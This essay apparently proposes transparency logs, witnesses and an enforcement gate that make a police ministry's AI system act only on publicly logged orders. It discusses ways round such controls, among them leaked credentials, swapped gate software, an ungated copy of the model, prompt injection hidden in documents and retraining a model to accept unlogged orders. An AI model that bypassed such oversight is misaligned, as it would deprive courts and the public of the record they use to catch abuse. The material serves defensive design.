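A foreign archive could witness a log even if the orders in it are secret. To check consistency, a witness needs only the checkpoint and a few hashes, so the archive could countersign the log without reading the orders. It would still learn how many entries the log has and how fast it grows.

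The signature rule can take account of these different loyalties. Syta and colleagues describe dividing witnesses into groups, such as geopolitical regions, each with its own threshold. Suppose a log has three groups of three witnesses, drawn from courts and auditors, from parliament, and from outside the state, and the gate requires two signatures from every group. A split view then requires at least one dishonest witness in each group. A plain 6-of-9 rule also requires three dishonest witnesses, but all three could be judges appointed by the same president. But under the group rule, any two witnesses in one group could stop the log by refusing to sign, so if parliament gave two of its three seats to the opposition, the opposition would have a veto.

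Whoever controls the gate's list of witness keys can defeat all these rules by replacing the witnesses. Each change to the list should therefore be recorded in the log and take effect only if enough of the existing witnesses have signed it. Syta and colleagues expect such lists to stay valid for three years or more, which leaves time for scrutiny.

### What the mathematics guarantees

*Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) proves four statements about the design of the web's certificate logs. The proofs treat log entries as arbitrary strings, so they also apply to a log of orders with the same structure.

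1. An operator cannot present two different lists of entries for the same checkpoint.
2. It cannot produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is missing from the list it presents for that checkpoint.
3. It cannot link two checkpoints with a valid consistency proof unless the later list begins with the whole of the earlier one.
4. A dishonest reader cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry that it promised to include.

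"Cannot" here means that cheating would require something cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the first three statements, Dowling and colleagues show how to turn any successful way of cheating into a way to find two inputs with the same hash. The fourth also assumes that nobody can forge the operator's signature. This fourth statement matters in politics because a ministry under investigation might otherwise discredit an honest log by claiming that entries had been lost.

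The proofs do not rule out a split view. Dowling and colleagues assume that gossip works and that all readers eventually share every checkpoint, but they do not establish how long this takes when an attacker controls part of the network. They also exclude cases where somebody fails to act, such as when a monitor sees a false certificate and tells nobody. An operator can always leave out an entry it promised to add, and cryptography can only provide evidence of the omission. Hicks reports similar results by Chase and Meiklejohn, who also found that readers can use this evidence to implicate the operator.

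In the police ministry's case, the proofs mean the operator can't quietly change the journalist order once honest outsiders have a checkpoint that covers it.

### How real logs fail

The recent failures of certificate logs were mostly ordinary breakdowns. In October 2025, a log run by Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, became unreliable. *Oak 2026h2 Availability* (Christofferson, 2025) reports that the log's availability for new submissions over 30 days fell as low as 98.5%, or almost 11 hours of downtime, while browser makers expect about 99%. A certificate authority can switch to another log, but a police force whose AI system depends on a single log would have to wait or would demand a way around it.

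Older logs can also fail by being slow. McPherrin notes that browsers may stop trusting a log that misses its deadline for adding a certificate. Software bugs can also cause a log to fail. *Certificate Transparency*, the status page of the small Swiss operator IPng Networks, lists a log that the company retired because of a bug in its software.

Damaged data in a log is hard to repair because an honest correction fails the same checks as a fraudulent change. If a faulty disk corrupts an entry before the software hashes it, the operator signs a root that includes the error. Correcting the entry later would make the log inconsistent with that root. The operator has to leave the error in place and explain it, or close the log and start another.

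Badly managed log closures also cause trouble. Operators split certificate logs into periods, usually of six months, and shut each one down after its certificates expire. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, a thread on a certificate log policy mailing list, one participant complained that operators had shut down logs before browsers formally retired them. If this continued, monitors could miss certificates that browsers still trusted.

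Old entries may survive only because volunteers save them. In May, the certificate authority DigiCert announced that it would turn off a group of old logs on 4 June (Roos, 2026). The next day, Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains a public archive of such logs, asked for copies of the ones he didn't yet have. Relying on volunteers may be good enough for expired certificates, but a court may need a police order decades later. The law should require a state log to be preserved permanently, and several institutions should hold copies. If the operator starts a new log each year, its first entry should contain the final checkpoint of the previous one, so that nobody can later replace a whole year's log.

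### Building a log in 2026

Certificate logs have recently become much cheaper to run. In the older design, a server with a large database computed a proof for each reader who asked. Newer logs publish the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each holding many hashes. Readers download the tiles they need and compute the proofs themselves, and the operator can distribute copies through standard web services.

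Let's Encrypt tested the new design for a year with three logs that recorded all of its certificates, which are the majority of those that browsers trust. McPherrin reports that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each log. The software, Sunlight, adds a certificate to the tree before it confirms receipt, so it has no later deadline to miss. Let's Encrypt then gave up the older design. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that the old logs would accept no new entries after 30 November 2025 and shut down on 28 February 2026.

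Valsorda led the new design, and his firm Geomys runs a log called Tuscolo on one server. *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (Valsorda, 2025) put the cost of hardware, data centre space and bandwidth at £7,760 ($10,350) a year. Valsorda later called his early estimates far too cautious. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the log software was using two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gigabytes of disk space.

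The savings over the old design are less certain. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes Let's Encrypt's statement that its old logs cost nearly a million dollars a year. MerkleMap, which monitors certificates, estimates that the databases should have cost at most $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud. It also refuses to support the new format, which it considers a step backward. A state log could lose readers in the same way if its operator changed the format to save money, and a log with fewer readers is less likely to expose misuse.

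A government doesn't need to write its own log software. Tessera, which the German planners chose, is a general-purpose library from Google for building tile-based logs. According to Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*, the library can add more than 10,000 entries a second on ordinary file storage and 5,000 on Google's cloud. The police ministry's 200,000 daily prompts would average between two and three a second, and its 60 mandates would add almost nothing to that load. In a smaller example, Valsorda changed 250 lines of code to add a log to a server that hands out public keys.

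Tessera also supports countersigning by witnesses, but finding suitable witnesses is harder than installing the software. A public network of them is growing, and several of its members run test machines with explicit warnings. Google's team tells users on Transparency.dev not to rely on its development witnesses "for any reason". Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of bugs and says that no one will be paged if the witness goes down. IPng Networks promises to support its test witness until December 2029 and publishes a key for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A state log would need witnesses with a legal duty to stay online and keys that still protect the record decades from now.

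On these figures, the computers for a log of orders would cost less than one employee. Most of the budget would go on staff on call at night, secure storage for the signing keys, and the witnesses' expenses. Even a small operator has to plan for physical risks. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025) describes putting the log's keys on an encrypted volume to keep them safe if somebody transports the machine.

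### Errors and personal data

Sooner or later, a clerk will type a suspect's name into a public field. The operator can't delete the entry without changing the root, but it can delete the text and keep the entry's hash, h6, because the proofs for all other entries need only the hash. Later readers could still confirm that h6 is the original hash, but they could no longer tell what the entry said.

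This is only a partial remedy. Monitors and archives may already have copies of the text, which the operator cannot make them delete. A hash can also reveal a short text. For example, someone could identify a hashed number plate by hashing every plate in the country, which takes minutes, and looking for a match. The software should therefore combine sensitive details with a long random string before hashing them, as cryptographic commitments do. Deleting both the details and the string then leaves a hash that nobody can use to check guesses. The German planners have yet to settle whether European law would treat this as erasure.

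Keeping personal data out of the tree is safer. Hicks distinguishes removing sensitive information before it enters a log from removing it before the operator releases the log to readers. For a log that anyone may copy, only the first gives real protection. The form's fixed lists and case numbers also help because they leave less room for free text, and the software can reject an entry that contains a name or a plate number. Sigsum, a log design for signatures, goes further by avoiding the arbitrary fields that certificate logs store.

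The operator also has to limit who can add entries, or anyone could add junk or a stranger's home address. Laurie and colleagues require each certificate to lead back to a known authority, partly to keep out spam. But they let logs accept certificates that have expired or break other rules, and they require logs to keep the full chain of signatures so that no authority can avoid blame. A log of orders should likewise accept any order signed with a recognised key, even a plainly unlawful one, because those are the orders an inspector most needs to find.

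Deletion for privacy gives the ministry a new way to hide orders. The head of investigations could claim that the journalist order contains personal data and have its text removed. To prevent this, each deletion should have its own entry stating the legal ground and the official who approved it. A court should also keep a sealed copy of the deleted text for as long as the law allows. A judge could later hash that copy and compare the result with h6 to check whether it is the order the ministry originally logged.

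## Making the AI system refuse orders that are not in the log

If the head of investigations never sent the journalist order of 17 March to the log, all the proofs would still succeed and the witnesses would still countersign each checkpoint, because none of these checks can detect an order that nobody entered. The official with the most to hide would also decide whether to submit the order.

The web had the same problem. *Certificate Transparency: a bird's-eye view*, an undated post by an engineer who worked on Chrome's logging checks, points out that a malicious certificate authority would not publish its bad certificates. Browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an attacker.

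A gate could block the AI system from acting on an order until there is evidence that the order has been logged. If an official kept an order out of the log to hide it, the system would not carry it out.

### The burglary order at the gate

For the burglary order of 3 March, the gate could work as follows.

1. The head of investigations signs the order with key 31, and the ministry sends it to the log operator. The operator adds an entry to the tree, signs a new checkpoint and collects the witnesses' signatures.
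2. The AI system prepares a search of the camera records. It sends the gate the query, the order, the inclusion proof and the countersigned checkpoint.
3. The gate checks the signature on the order and confirms that key 31 belonged to the head of investigations on 3 March.
4. It checks the inclusion proof and confirms that enough witnesses have signed the checkpoint.
5. It compares the query with the order. The camera must be one of the 40 listed, the records must date from 1 February or later, the order must not have expired, and the number plate must match the commitment in the entry.
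6. It looks for a later entry that revokes the order.
7. If all the checks succeed, the gate records its decision and passes the query to the camera database. Otherwise it refuses and records the refusal.

The sixth step is harder than it looks, because there is no short proof that an entry is absent from a log. At 60 mandates a day, the gate can keep its own copy of the log and check every new entry. It should also require a recent checkpoint, perhaps less than an hour old. Otherwise the ministry could cut the gate's connection just before a court revokes an order, and the gate would miss the revocation.

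*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a similar gate for company agents. The gate checks the agent's kill switch on every request, so it stops a revoked agent immediately instead of waiting for its credentials to expire. It also refuses any type of action it doesn't recognise, and records these refusals with the names of the request's parameters but not their values, which keeps personal data out of the record.

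If the official had logged the journalist order, the gate would let it through, because the order is formally valid. The gate only ensures that the order can't take effect without an entry that other people can find.

### Closing the ways round the gate

A gate achieves little if the AI system can reach the database without it. In the example in *Five Primitives*, the gate only sends its decision back to the agent, so an agent with its own password for the database could ignore a refusal. Zhang's PunkGo likewise leaves it to others to confine the agent.

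Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, a preprint from the company AlphaBitCore, set out conditions under which the record of an agent's work must be complete. In their design, the AI only proposes actions. A gateway allows or refuses them, a separate component called the effector carries them out, and a recorder keeps the log. The proof needs three things to be true:

- Only the effector's credentials can make lasting changes to the protected data.
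- Before each change, the effector must send a record to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement.
- Nobody has stolen the recorder's signing key.

Every change then has to pass through the effector, which cannot proceed without an acknowledgement that nobody else can forge, so each change is recorded before it happens. Rhodes and Kang prove this for changes to data, but the same reasoning applies to a camera search if the database accepts queries only from the effector.

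Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the argument fails if a credential leaks. In a real ministry, the backup software, the database administrators and a few contractors probably all have accounts that can read the camera records. Someone would have to find each account and either close it or route it through the gate, which is likely to be more work than building the gate.

The checks themselves are fast. In a prototype on one machine, they added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple action, raising its time from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, though the prototype had no outside log or witnesses to wait for. Rhodes and Kang also tried to bypass the gateway and to alter records, with 10,000 trials of each attack, and the validator rejected every one. They point out that these results confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure its security, since the trials left out attackers who steal or forge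 a signing key.

The people who run the gate's computer are another weak point. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate signer that must sign every call an agent makes using credentials. The signer keeps a chain of records and attaches the latest hash to each call, so each outside service holds evidence of the chain's state. An administrator can stop the signer, but others can prove the gap this leaves. Changes to files on the agent's own machine need no credentials, so the signer must rely on the agent's software to report them.

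An administrator could also replace the gate's program with one that approves everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests remote attestation, in which a chip in the computer signs a statement of which program is running. Outsiders can compare that statement with the published version of the gate. They have to trust the chip and its key, but that is better than trusting the ministry. A simpler safeguard is to have another institution run both the database and the gate.

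### Accepting a promise or demanding a proof

Browsers are less strict than the gate in the example. They accept a signed certificate timestamp, which is the log's promise to add a certificate. The log usually has 24 hours to do so, a limit called the maximum merge delay. According to the Chrome engineer's post, browsers accept a promise because adding a certificate to a log could take minutes or hours, and the certificate authorities didn't want someone else's slow system to hold up their business.

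This convenience delays the discovery of false certificates. Laurie and colleagues state that a false certificate can be in use for up to the maximum merge delay before anyone can find it in the log, even if the log works correctly. A delay of a day may be tolerable for a certificate that a site uses for months, but it is too long for the journalist order, because the AI system could search all 2,600 cameras and report her movements before the entry appeared.

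A dishonest operator might also never add the order. To catch this on the web, someone has to ask the log for an inclusion proof for each timestamp. According to the Chrome engineer's post, no major browser did this at the time of writing, but web timestamps reach many people. The promise for an order might reach only the ministry's gate, and an administrator who deleted it would destroy the evidence. A gate that accepts promises should therefore send a copy of each one to an outside monitor. It could also require promises from two operators, so that keeping an order out of the logs would require both to break their promises.

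| What the gate demands | Wait for a new order | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise | One exchange with the operator | An order that stays invisible until the deadline, or permanently if the operator breaks its promise |
| Inclusion proof | Until the next checkpoint | An order in a version of the log that the operator shows only to the gate |
| Inclusion proof and witness signatures | Until enough witnesses have signed that checkpoint | An order in a split view that enough dishonest witnesses have signed |

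If the operator signs a checkpoint every ten seconds, an order waits five seconds on average for its inclusion proof. The gate then waits for the slowest witness signature it needs, which under a 7-of-9 rule is the seventh to arrive. Public bodies with ordinary IT departments may take longer to sign than the few seconds that Syta and colleagues measured in simulations.

The ministry waits only once for each order, because later searches under the same mandate can reuse the inclusion proof. The 200,000 daily prompts don't have to wait. Even a delay of several minutes would matter little for an order that lasts 30 days, so the gate should require the witnesses' signatures. Newer log software also adds an entry before it confirms receipt, which removes much of the original reason for accepting promises.

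Even then, the AI system could finish a search before anyone reads the log entry. Only a waiting period between logging an order and carrying it out would prevent that.

### Unpublished rules in American law

Since 1935, the US Federal Register Act has limited the legal force of certain unpublished government documents. If the Act requires the government to publish a document, the document is not valid against anyone who lacks actual knowledge of it until the government has filed it with the Office of the Federal Register and made a copy available for public inspection.

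A Supreme Court case earlier that year had shown why such a rule was needed. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, oil companies challenged production limits in a federal petroleum code. An executive order had accidentally removed the relevant paragraph from the code in 1933, but the companies, the prosecutors and the lower courts had all continued as though it were still in force. The Court observed that this part of the challenge concerned a provision that did not exist.

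The Act is a useful precedent, but copying it would leave two gaps. It doesn't require publication of executive orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff, and an instruction to an agency's own AI system would probably fall within that exception. The exception for actual knowledge makes sense for a citizen who knew the rule, but it would defeat the purpose of a gate because an AI system always knows of an order it has received.

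Courts also apply the Act only after someone has objected to a rule, whereas a gate acts beforehand. The law could support the gate by denying legal effect to the results of unlogged orders. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a technical version of this, in which each approved action produces a signed receipt that the next action can require. For example, the prosecutors' system could reject camera evidence without a receipt for the search. A ministry that bypassed the gate then couldn't use the information in court, but it could still use it to intimidate someone.

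### Trustees who hold the decryption key

Another way to enforce logging is to encrypt the data and give the key to outsiders. In transparent decryption, several trustees hold shares of the decryption key and use them only if the request is in the log. In *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023) describe the trustees as simple automatic processes that charities or foundations could run, or that could run on dedicated chips.

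A trustee stores its key share, a signing key and the last root hash it accepted. Each request to decrypt comes with a new root, an inclusion proof for the request and a consistency proof from the old root. If both proofs are valid, the trustee does its part of the decryption and replaces the old root with the new one; otherwise it does nothing.

A person whose data is in the system can also send the trustee a random number, which the trustee signs together with its current root. She can tell from the signature that the answer is fresh and which version of the log the trustee relies on, so she would notice if the operator showed her a different version. If she can't access the log, Cheval and colleagues advise her to assume that someone has decrypted her data.

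The ministry could encrypt each day of each camera's records under a separate key, and encrypt those keys so that only the trustees can release them. Outside a leap year, the burglary order would need 2,440 keys (40 cameras over 61 days) and the journalist order 356,200 (2,600 cameras over 137 days). If every release required a logged request, the scale of the journalist search would be visible even if the official had lied in the scope field.

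Cheval and colleagues verified this kind of system with ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on security protocols by an adversary who controls the network. They proved that if an honest person can read and verify the log, and anyone else learns her encrypted secret, she will find the decryption request in the log. The proof holds even if the log operator and the person requesting decryption are both dishonest.

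ProVerif tends to run forever when a protocol includes a structure as complex as a Merkle tree, so the researchers split the proof in two. First they listed seven properties that a log must have, such as that an entry remains present after the log grows and that two different lists never share a root, and proved that Merkle trees have all seven. Then they assumed these properties and proved that the protocol is secure. They verified Certificate Transparency in the same way. Earlier proofs had replaced the tree with a plain list or a trusted database.

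The main assumption is that the trustees behave correctly. The model also leaves out the splitting of the key into shares, so the proof doesn't cover schemes such as one in which any three of five trustees can decrypt. In such a scheme, three dishonest trustees could decrypt records secretly, and three absent ones could block every search. Encryption also controls only who can read the data, so it can't stop an order to freeze a bank account, and it can't take back records the ministry has already decrypted and copied.

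### A model trained to refuse

A developer could train the model to refuse unlogged orders instead of building a gate. But language models are unreliable at computing hashes, so the model would need a program to check the proof that an order is in the log and report the result. Whoever controls that program could make it report that every order is logged. Someone who controls the model could also train it to accept unlogged orders.

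Outsiders can also manipulate a model through what it reads, for example by hiding instructions in a document. Rhodes and Kang note that such an attack leaves no observable change in the model, and they conclude that the barrier has to stand between the proposed action and its effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise argues that safety cannot rest on the model's alignment alone. It applies complete mediation, an old computer security principle under which the system checks every access when it happens instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start.

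Training the model to refuse unlogged orders can help when requests do not pass through the gate. An official might ask the system to work out from published articles which civil servants are probably the journalist's sources. The request may never reach the gate because it needs no access to a guarded database, but the model could still refuse it. A copy of the model would also keep the trained refusal, at least until somebody removed it.

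*Five Primitives* points out that the gate's checks would run in the same way even if somebody had replaced part of the agent's software the day before, so the gate would not detect the change. But those checks give the same result every time, whereas a developer would have to measure how often each new model fails to refuse. So it is probably best to use both safeguards, with the gate as the main barrier and a model trained to stop when it finds no gate.

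### Outages and emergencies

Sooner or later the log will be unavailable when the police need it, and the gate can then either stop the AI system or let it continue. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets agents keep working when its blockchain is unreachable, but the period in which an intruder could alter recent records grows until the connection returns. If the ministry's gate also let the system continue, an official could disconnect the log on purpose and give the system orders that are not in it.

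Stopping does little harm in a short outage. The gate already holds the proofs for existing orders, so searches under those orders can continue until its latest checkpoint is an hour old. New orders have to wait as soon as the outage begins, and in a longer outage all ordinary searches stop. Let's Encrypt's troubled log was down for almost 11 hours in 30 days. That much downtime would have delayed about 27 of the ministry's 1,800 monthly mandates if they were spread evenly over day and night.

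A second log greatly reduces downtime. If each log is down 1.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once for only about ten minutes a month. The gate could accept an order from either log, although monitors would then have to read both.

Some orders can't wait even ten minutes. If someone kidnaps a child during an outage, the police need to trace the car at once. The gate therefore needs an emergency path, and officials will be tempted to use it for ordinary work because it is quicker. Several rules would make it less attractive:

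- It covers a short list of urgent tasks. It never covers new signing keys, changes to the witness list or new standing instructions.
- A duty judge signs the order as well as the police official.
- The order expires after six hours, and nobody can renew it by the same path.
- The gate stores the order and sends it to the log itself once the connection returns, with a mark that shows it was an emergency.
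- A court gives the gate a small stock of single-use codes, perhaps ten. Each emergency order uses one, and the court replaces it only after reviewing the order.

The codes matter most, because they make review a condition of further use. Without them, the ministry could promise reviews and never hold them. The log would also show the number of emergency orders, which readers could compare with the log's downtime. With two logs, outages alone should delay fewer than one mandate a month, so 50 emergency orders in a month would suggest that the ministry was using the emergency path routinely.

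### Comparing the log with a second record

There may be a way around the gate that its owner doesn't know about. An auditor can't find it without a record written by someone other than the AI system and the ministry. Suppose a roads agency runs the camera database and keeps its own log of searches. For one day, the agency's log lists 1,204 searches and the gate's log lists 1,203. The search missing from the gate's log was for the journalist's car and was made from an administrator's account at 2:14 a.m.

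An auditor has to check both that every action is in the log and that every logged action happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) gives a precise version of this check for changes to a collection of files or other objects. After an agent's run, the auditor lists the changes that happened and the changes that the log records as approved and carried out. The two lists must match by operation and target, with repeats counted. If repeats weren't counted, an officer could hide a second search for the same car behind an approved one. An unrecorded change suggests that there is a way to bypass the gate, and a log entry with no matching change may be forged.

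The second record also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording an action at all and recording enough to reconstruct it. If the roads agency logged only that a search was made, the totals could match even if an officer had looked up his former wife's car instead of the burglars' van. The agency's log should therefore include the plate, the cameras and the dates, and it would need the same protection as the ministry's closed log.

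Zhao lets an auditor find a claim such as "every search had a logged order" supported, contradicted or undecidable. One search without an order contradicts the claim, as long as the log of orders is complete for the period. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every search. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The auditor can't tell who sent the fourth because a person might have used the agent's account. The ministry can avoid this problem by giving its AI system an account that no person can use.

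Zhao also proves that better signatures can't replace the second record. Adding one illegal search to any history in which all searches had orders doesn't change the auditor's evidence if the search leaves no trace in the independent records and the ministry omits it from its own log. An auditor who declares the claim supported for the original history would also do so for the altered one, where it is false. Zhao cites a test, reported in a preprint, of 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

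### Orders beyond the reach of any log

Some orders never reach the gate, as when an official telephones an officer and tells him to run the search by hand. The roads agency's log might record that search, but it wouldn't record an order to follow the journalist on foot, or a question to the AI system that needs only public information.

A more serious gap opens if whoever controls the model runs a second copy without the gate, especially if the agency and the company that supplies the model cooperate. The copy still could not read the camera records if the database accepts requests only from the gate, or if the trustees hold the key, so guarding the data and the tools is safer than guarding only one installation of the model. But the copy could use public data, records the ministry had already decrypted, and anything else its controller owns. Nothing it did would appear in the log, and outsiders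 could learn of it only from other evidence, such as purchases of computing hardware or a report from a staff member.

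## Reading the log and recognising misuse

Once a gate forces every order into the log, an official who wants to abuse the AI system has to hope that nobody reads the entry or that readers mistake it for an ordinary one. This hope is often reasonable, because few entries look improper on their own. To recognise misuse, a reader has to compare them with something else.

The owner of a web domain can recognise an invalid certificate in the public logs because, unlike a stranger reading them, the owner knows which certificates are valid. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ*, written for a computer science course, gives the example of MIT comparing the logged certificates for its own domain with a list of the valid ones.

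An office that signs orders can use the same method to detect orders signed with a stolen key. The head of investigations could keep a list of the orders he has signed, on a computer that doesn't hold key 31. Every night, a program would compare the list with the new log entries under that key. If a thief signed an order on Tuesday, the program would report it by Wednesday morning, and nobody would need to judge the order's purpose. Most alarms would probably come from mistakes, such as a secretary forgetting to add an order to the list.

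This check doesn't catch misuse by the official himself, because the journalist order is on his own list. An outside reader needs other reasons to doubt the order's stated purpose.

### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015, Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. SecurityWeek reported that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it, and that Symantec said its staff had made it for testing.

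Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a record kept by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, dates the practice to April 2009. The logs couldn't have helped for most of that time, because Chrome began to require logging only in 2015, and only for certificates with the most thorough identity checks.

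Google recognised the first certificate because it owned the domain. But in January 2017, a researcher named Andrew Ayer found faulty certificates for domains he didn't own. He searched the logs for certificates with "test" or "example" in their details and found about 270 suspicious ones from several authorities. Symantec's account, *Issue T*, traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a partner company that handled requests on Symantec's behalf.

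Outsiders could also use both searches to check an institution's own account of its failures. If the police ministry admitted to three improper camera orders and called them isolated, outsiders could search the log for other orders with the same approver, the same case number or an equally wide scope, without having to rely on the ministry's audit.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

An owner with the right list can still fail to check the log. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the numerical address 1.1.1.1 that helps millions of devices find websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were internal tests. To exploit a certificate,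 an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina, as Microsoft's did by default. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done so.

Fina entered the certificates in the public logs, but no one publicly pointed them out until a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour. The other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months.

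Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and offers its customers a monitor that warns them of false certificates. It gives three reasons why it missed these:

- Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- It manages so many names that its staff couldn't check every new certificate by hand, and it had not built a good enough filter.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

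Cloudflare staff then misjudged two warnings sent through the company's bug-reporting programme on 2 and 3 September. The company began investigating only after a report appeared on a public mailing list later on 3 September.

Once people knew which authority to look at, they found other faults quickly. On 3 September, Youfu Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, sent a Mozilla mailing list details of three certificates that were still valid. By the next evening, other readers had pointed to a Fina certificate for an address assigned to Oracle, several for private network addresses, and some for names that contained spaces. Anyone could have inspected these certificates earlier, but few people had a reason to check a small authority that most browsers didn't trust.

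Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not, so these certificates would still have worked if Fina had left them out of the logs.

Domain owners who rely on someone else's monitor may also miss certificates. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared five monitoring services on about three million certificates for 6,000 websites. None of the five could guarantee a complete list for a domain, and for some domains even their combined results were probably incomplete. Few owners could monitor the logs themselves, because the smallest set they would have to follow grew by about five million records a day.

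A log of mandates avoids most of this trouble because it is small. The ministry's log gains about 1,800 entries a month, so any newspaper could download all of it. A checkpoint includes the number of entries, so the newspaper can check whether its copy is complete.

### What number-plate search logs revealed

American police forces already keep a large log of what officials ask an AI-based system to do. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that use image recognition to read number plates. An officer can search for a plate without a warrant by typing it in with a reason, and the system records the search. The records resemble the ministry's prompts more than its mandates, but they show what happens when outsiders read a log of official acts.

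The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of these cases. Investigators said 26 of the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

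In December 2025, a driver in Milwaukee typed his plate into Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs obtained through public records requests, and found that one officer had searched for it many times. *Milwaukee officer charged in flock camera misuse* (Luthern and Clarey, 2026) reports that detectives then counted 55 searches for his car in two months and 124 for the car of a person the officer was dating. The officer had given "investigation" as the reason, although neither car was under investigation. He pleaded not guilty at his first court appearance (The Marshall Project, 2026).

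This driver could fill the same role as the domain owner because the log showed plate numbers and he knew his own. He also had a fair idea of whether the police had a legitimate reason to look for him. The target of an abusive order can therefore recognise it if the log lets them find it.

In Georgia, a woman learned from the same website that her former boyfriend, a police chief, had looked up her car and her daughter's roughly 600 times. He had told her he had done it once. She didn't feel safe complaining to the department he led, which was also the body best placed to read its own log. A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. State investigators later arrested him, and he died before trial.

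*Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), by the civil liberties law firm Institute for Justice, reports that most of the dozens of cases it reviewed came to light because victims complained, and that internal investigations first uncovered only a few. According to its case list, audits uncovered at least six cases and reporters at least five, and some of those reporters had noticed odd patterns in published logs. The firm considers its list an undercount. Victims are most likely to complain when an officer reveals what he knows, so officers who keep quiet are probably underrepresented.

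Other readers looked for policies they objected to instead of individual offenders. According to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, the news site 404 Media and other reporters found thousands of searches in local logs with labels such as "ICE" and "deportee", and one related to an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025, and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. In another analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had entered search reasons that stereotyped Romani people, often without naming a crime.

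These findings depended on officers writing down what they were doing. An officer who typed "protest" probably saw nothing wrong with the search, but someone who expects an objection will choose a blander word.

### Vague reasons and innocent explanations

About 20% of the searches EFF reviewed had a reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". In Joplin, Missouri, a local group found that 85% of police searches had a one-word reason and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that officers entered "TBD" for more than 6,300 searches. The officer who typed "LMAO" searched more than 19,000 cameras.

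In June 2025 Flock began to block searches when an officer entered a reason that state law forbids, such as abortion in Illinois. The ACLU of South Dakota says that officers soon learned to type "investigation" or "hehehe" instead. Flock later replaced free text with a list of offences. EFF objects that the list makes improper searches look uniform, since an officer can pick any crime without giving proof. The list also removes a clue for supervisors, who could question an officer who had typed a joke as the reason.

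Case numbers are harder to fake, but EFF warned in 2025 that officers could attach a genuine one to an unrelated search. The head of investigations did the same when he put the burglary case number on the journalist order. A reader can catch this only by comparing the order with the case file.

Readers can also mistake a legitimate search for misuse. When EFF asked police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search labelled "Employment Background", the chief said that his investigator had chosen the words badly and that the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, found during a background check. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, had logged 35 searches about pupils' home addresses. They told EFF that they had been investigating suspected false statements by parents, and promised to record such searches more clearly. EFF had to take both explanations largely on trust because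 it could not verify them from the log, but an inspector with access to the files could have checked them.

### What Flock later withheld

In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names, plate numbers, vehicle descriptions and free-text reasons from its network audits, which show a police department how other agencies have searched its cameras. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that this would protect active investigations and officers' safety. Van Pelt, who writes for Have I Been Flocked, points out that Flock had promised a permanent audit trail, and reproduces entries from 2024 in which "REDACTED" has replaced the names and plates.

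If the log had been stored in a Merkle tree, a reader with an old copy could have proved that the 2024 entries used to contain more fields. But the tree would not have stopped Flock from leaving those fields out of new entries. The law that sets up a log of orders should therefore list the fields that must be public, so that neither the ministry nor its supplier can drop one by changing the software.

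Flock has a point about active investigations, and the ministry's log hides plate numbers for the same reason. But hiding them also prevents the journalist from finding the order about her. One compromise is to let a car's owner ask an inspector, some months after an order expires, whether it named her car.

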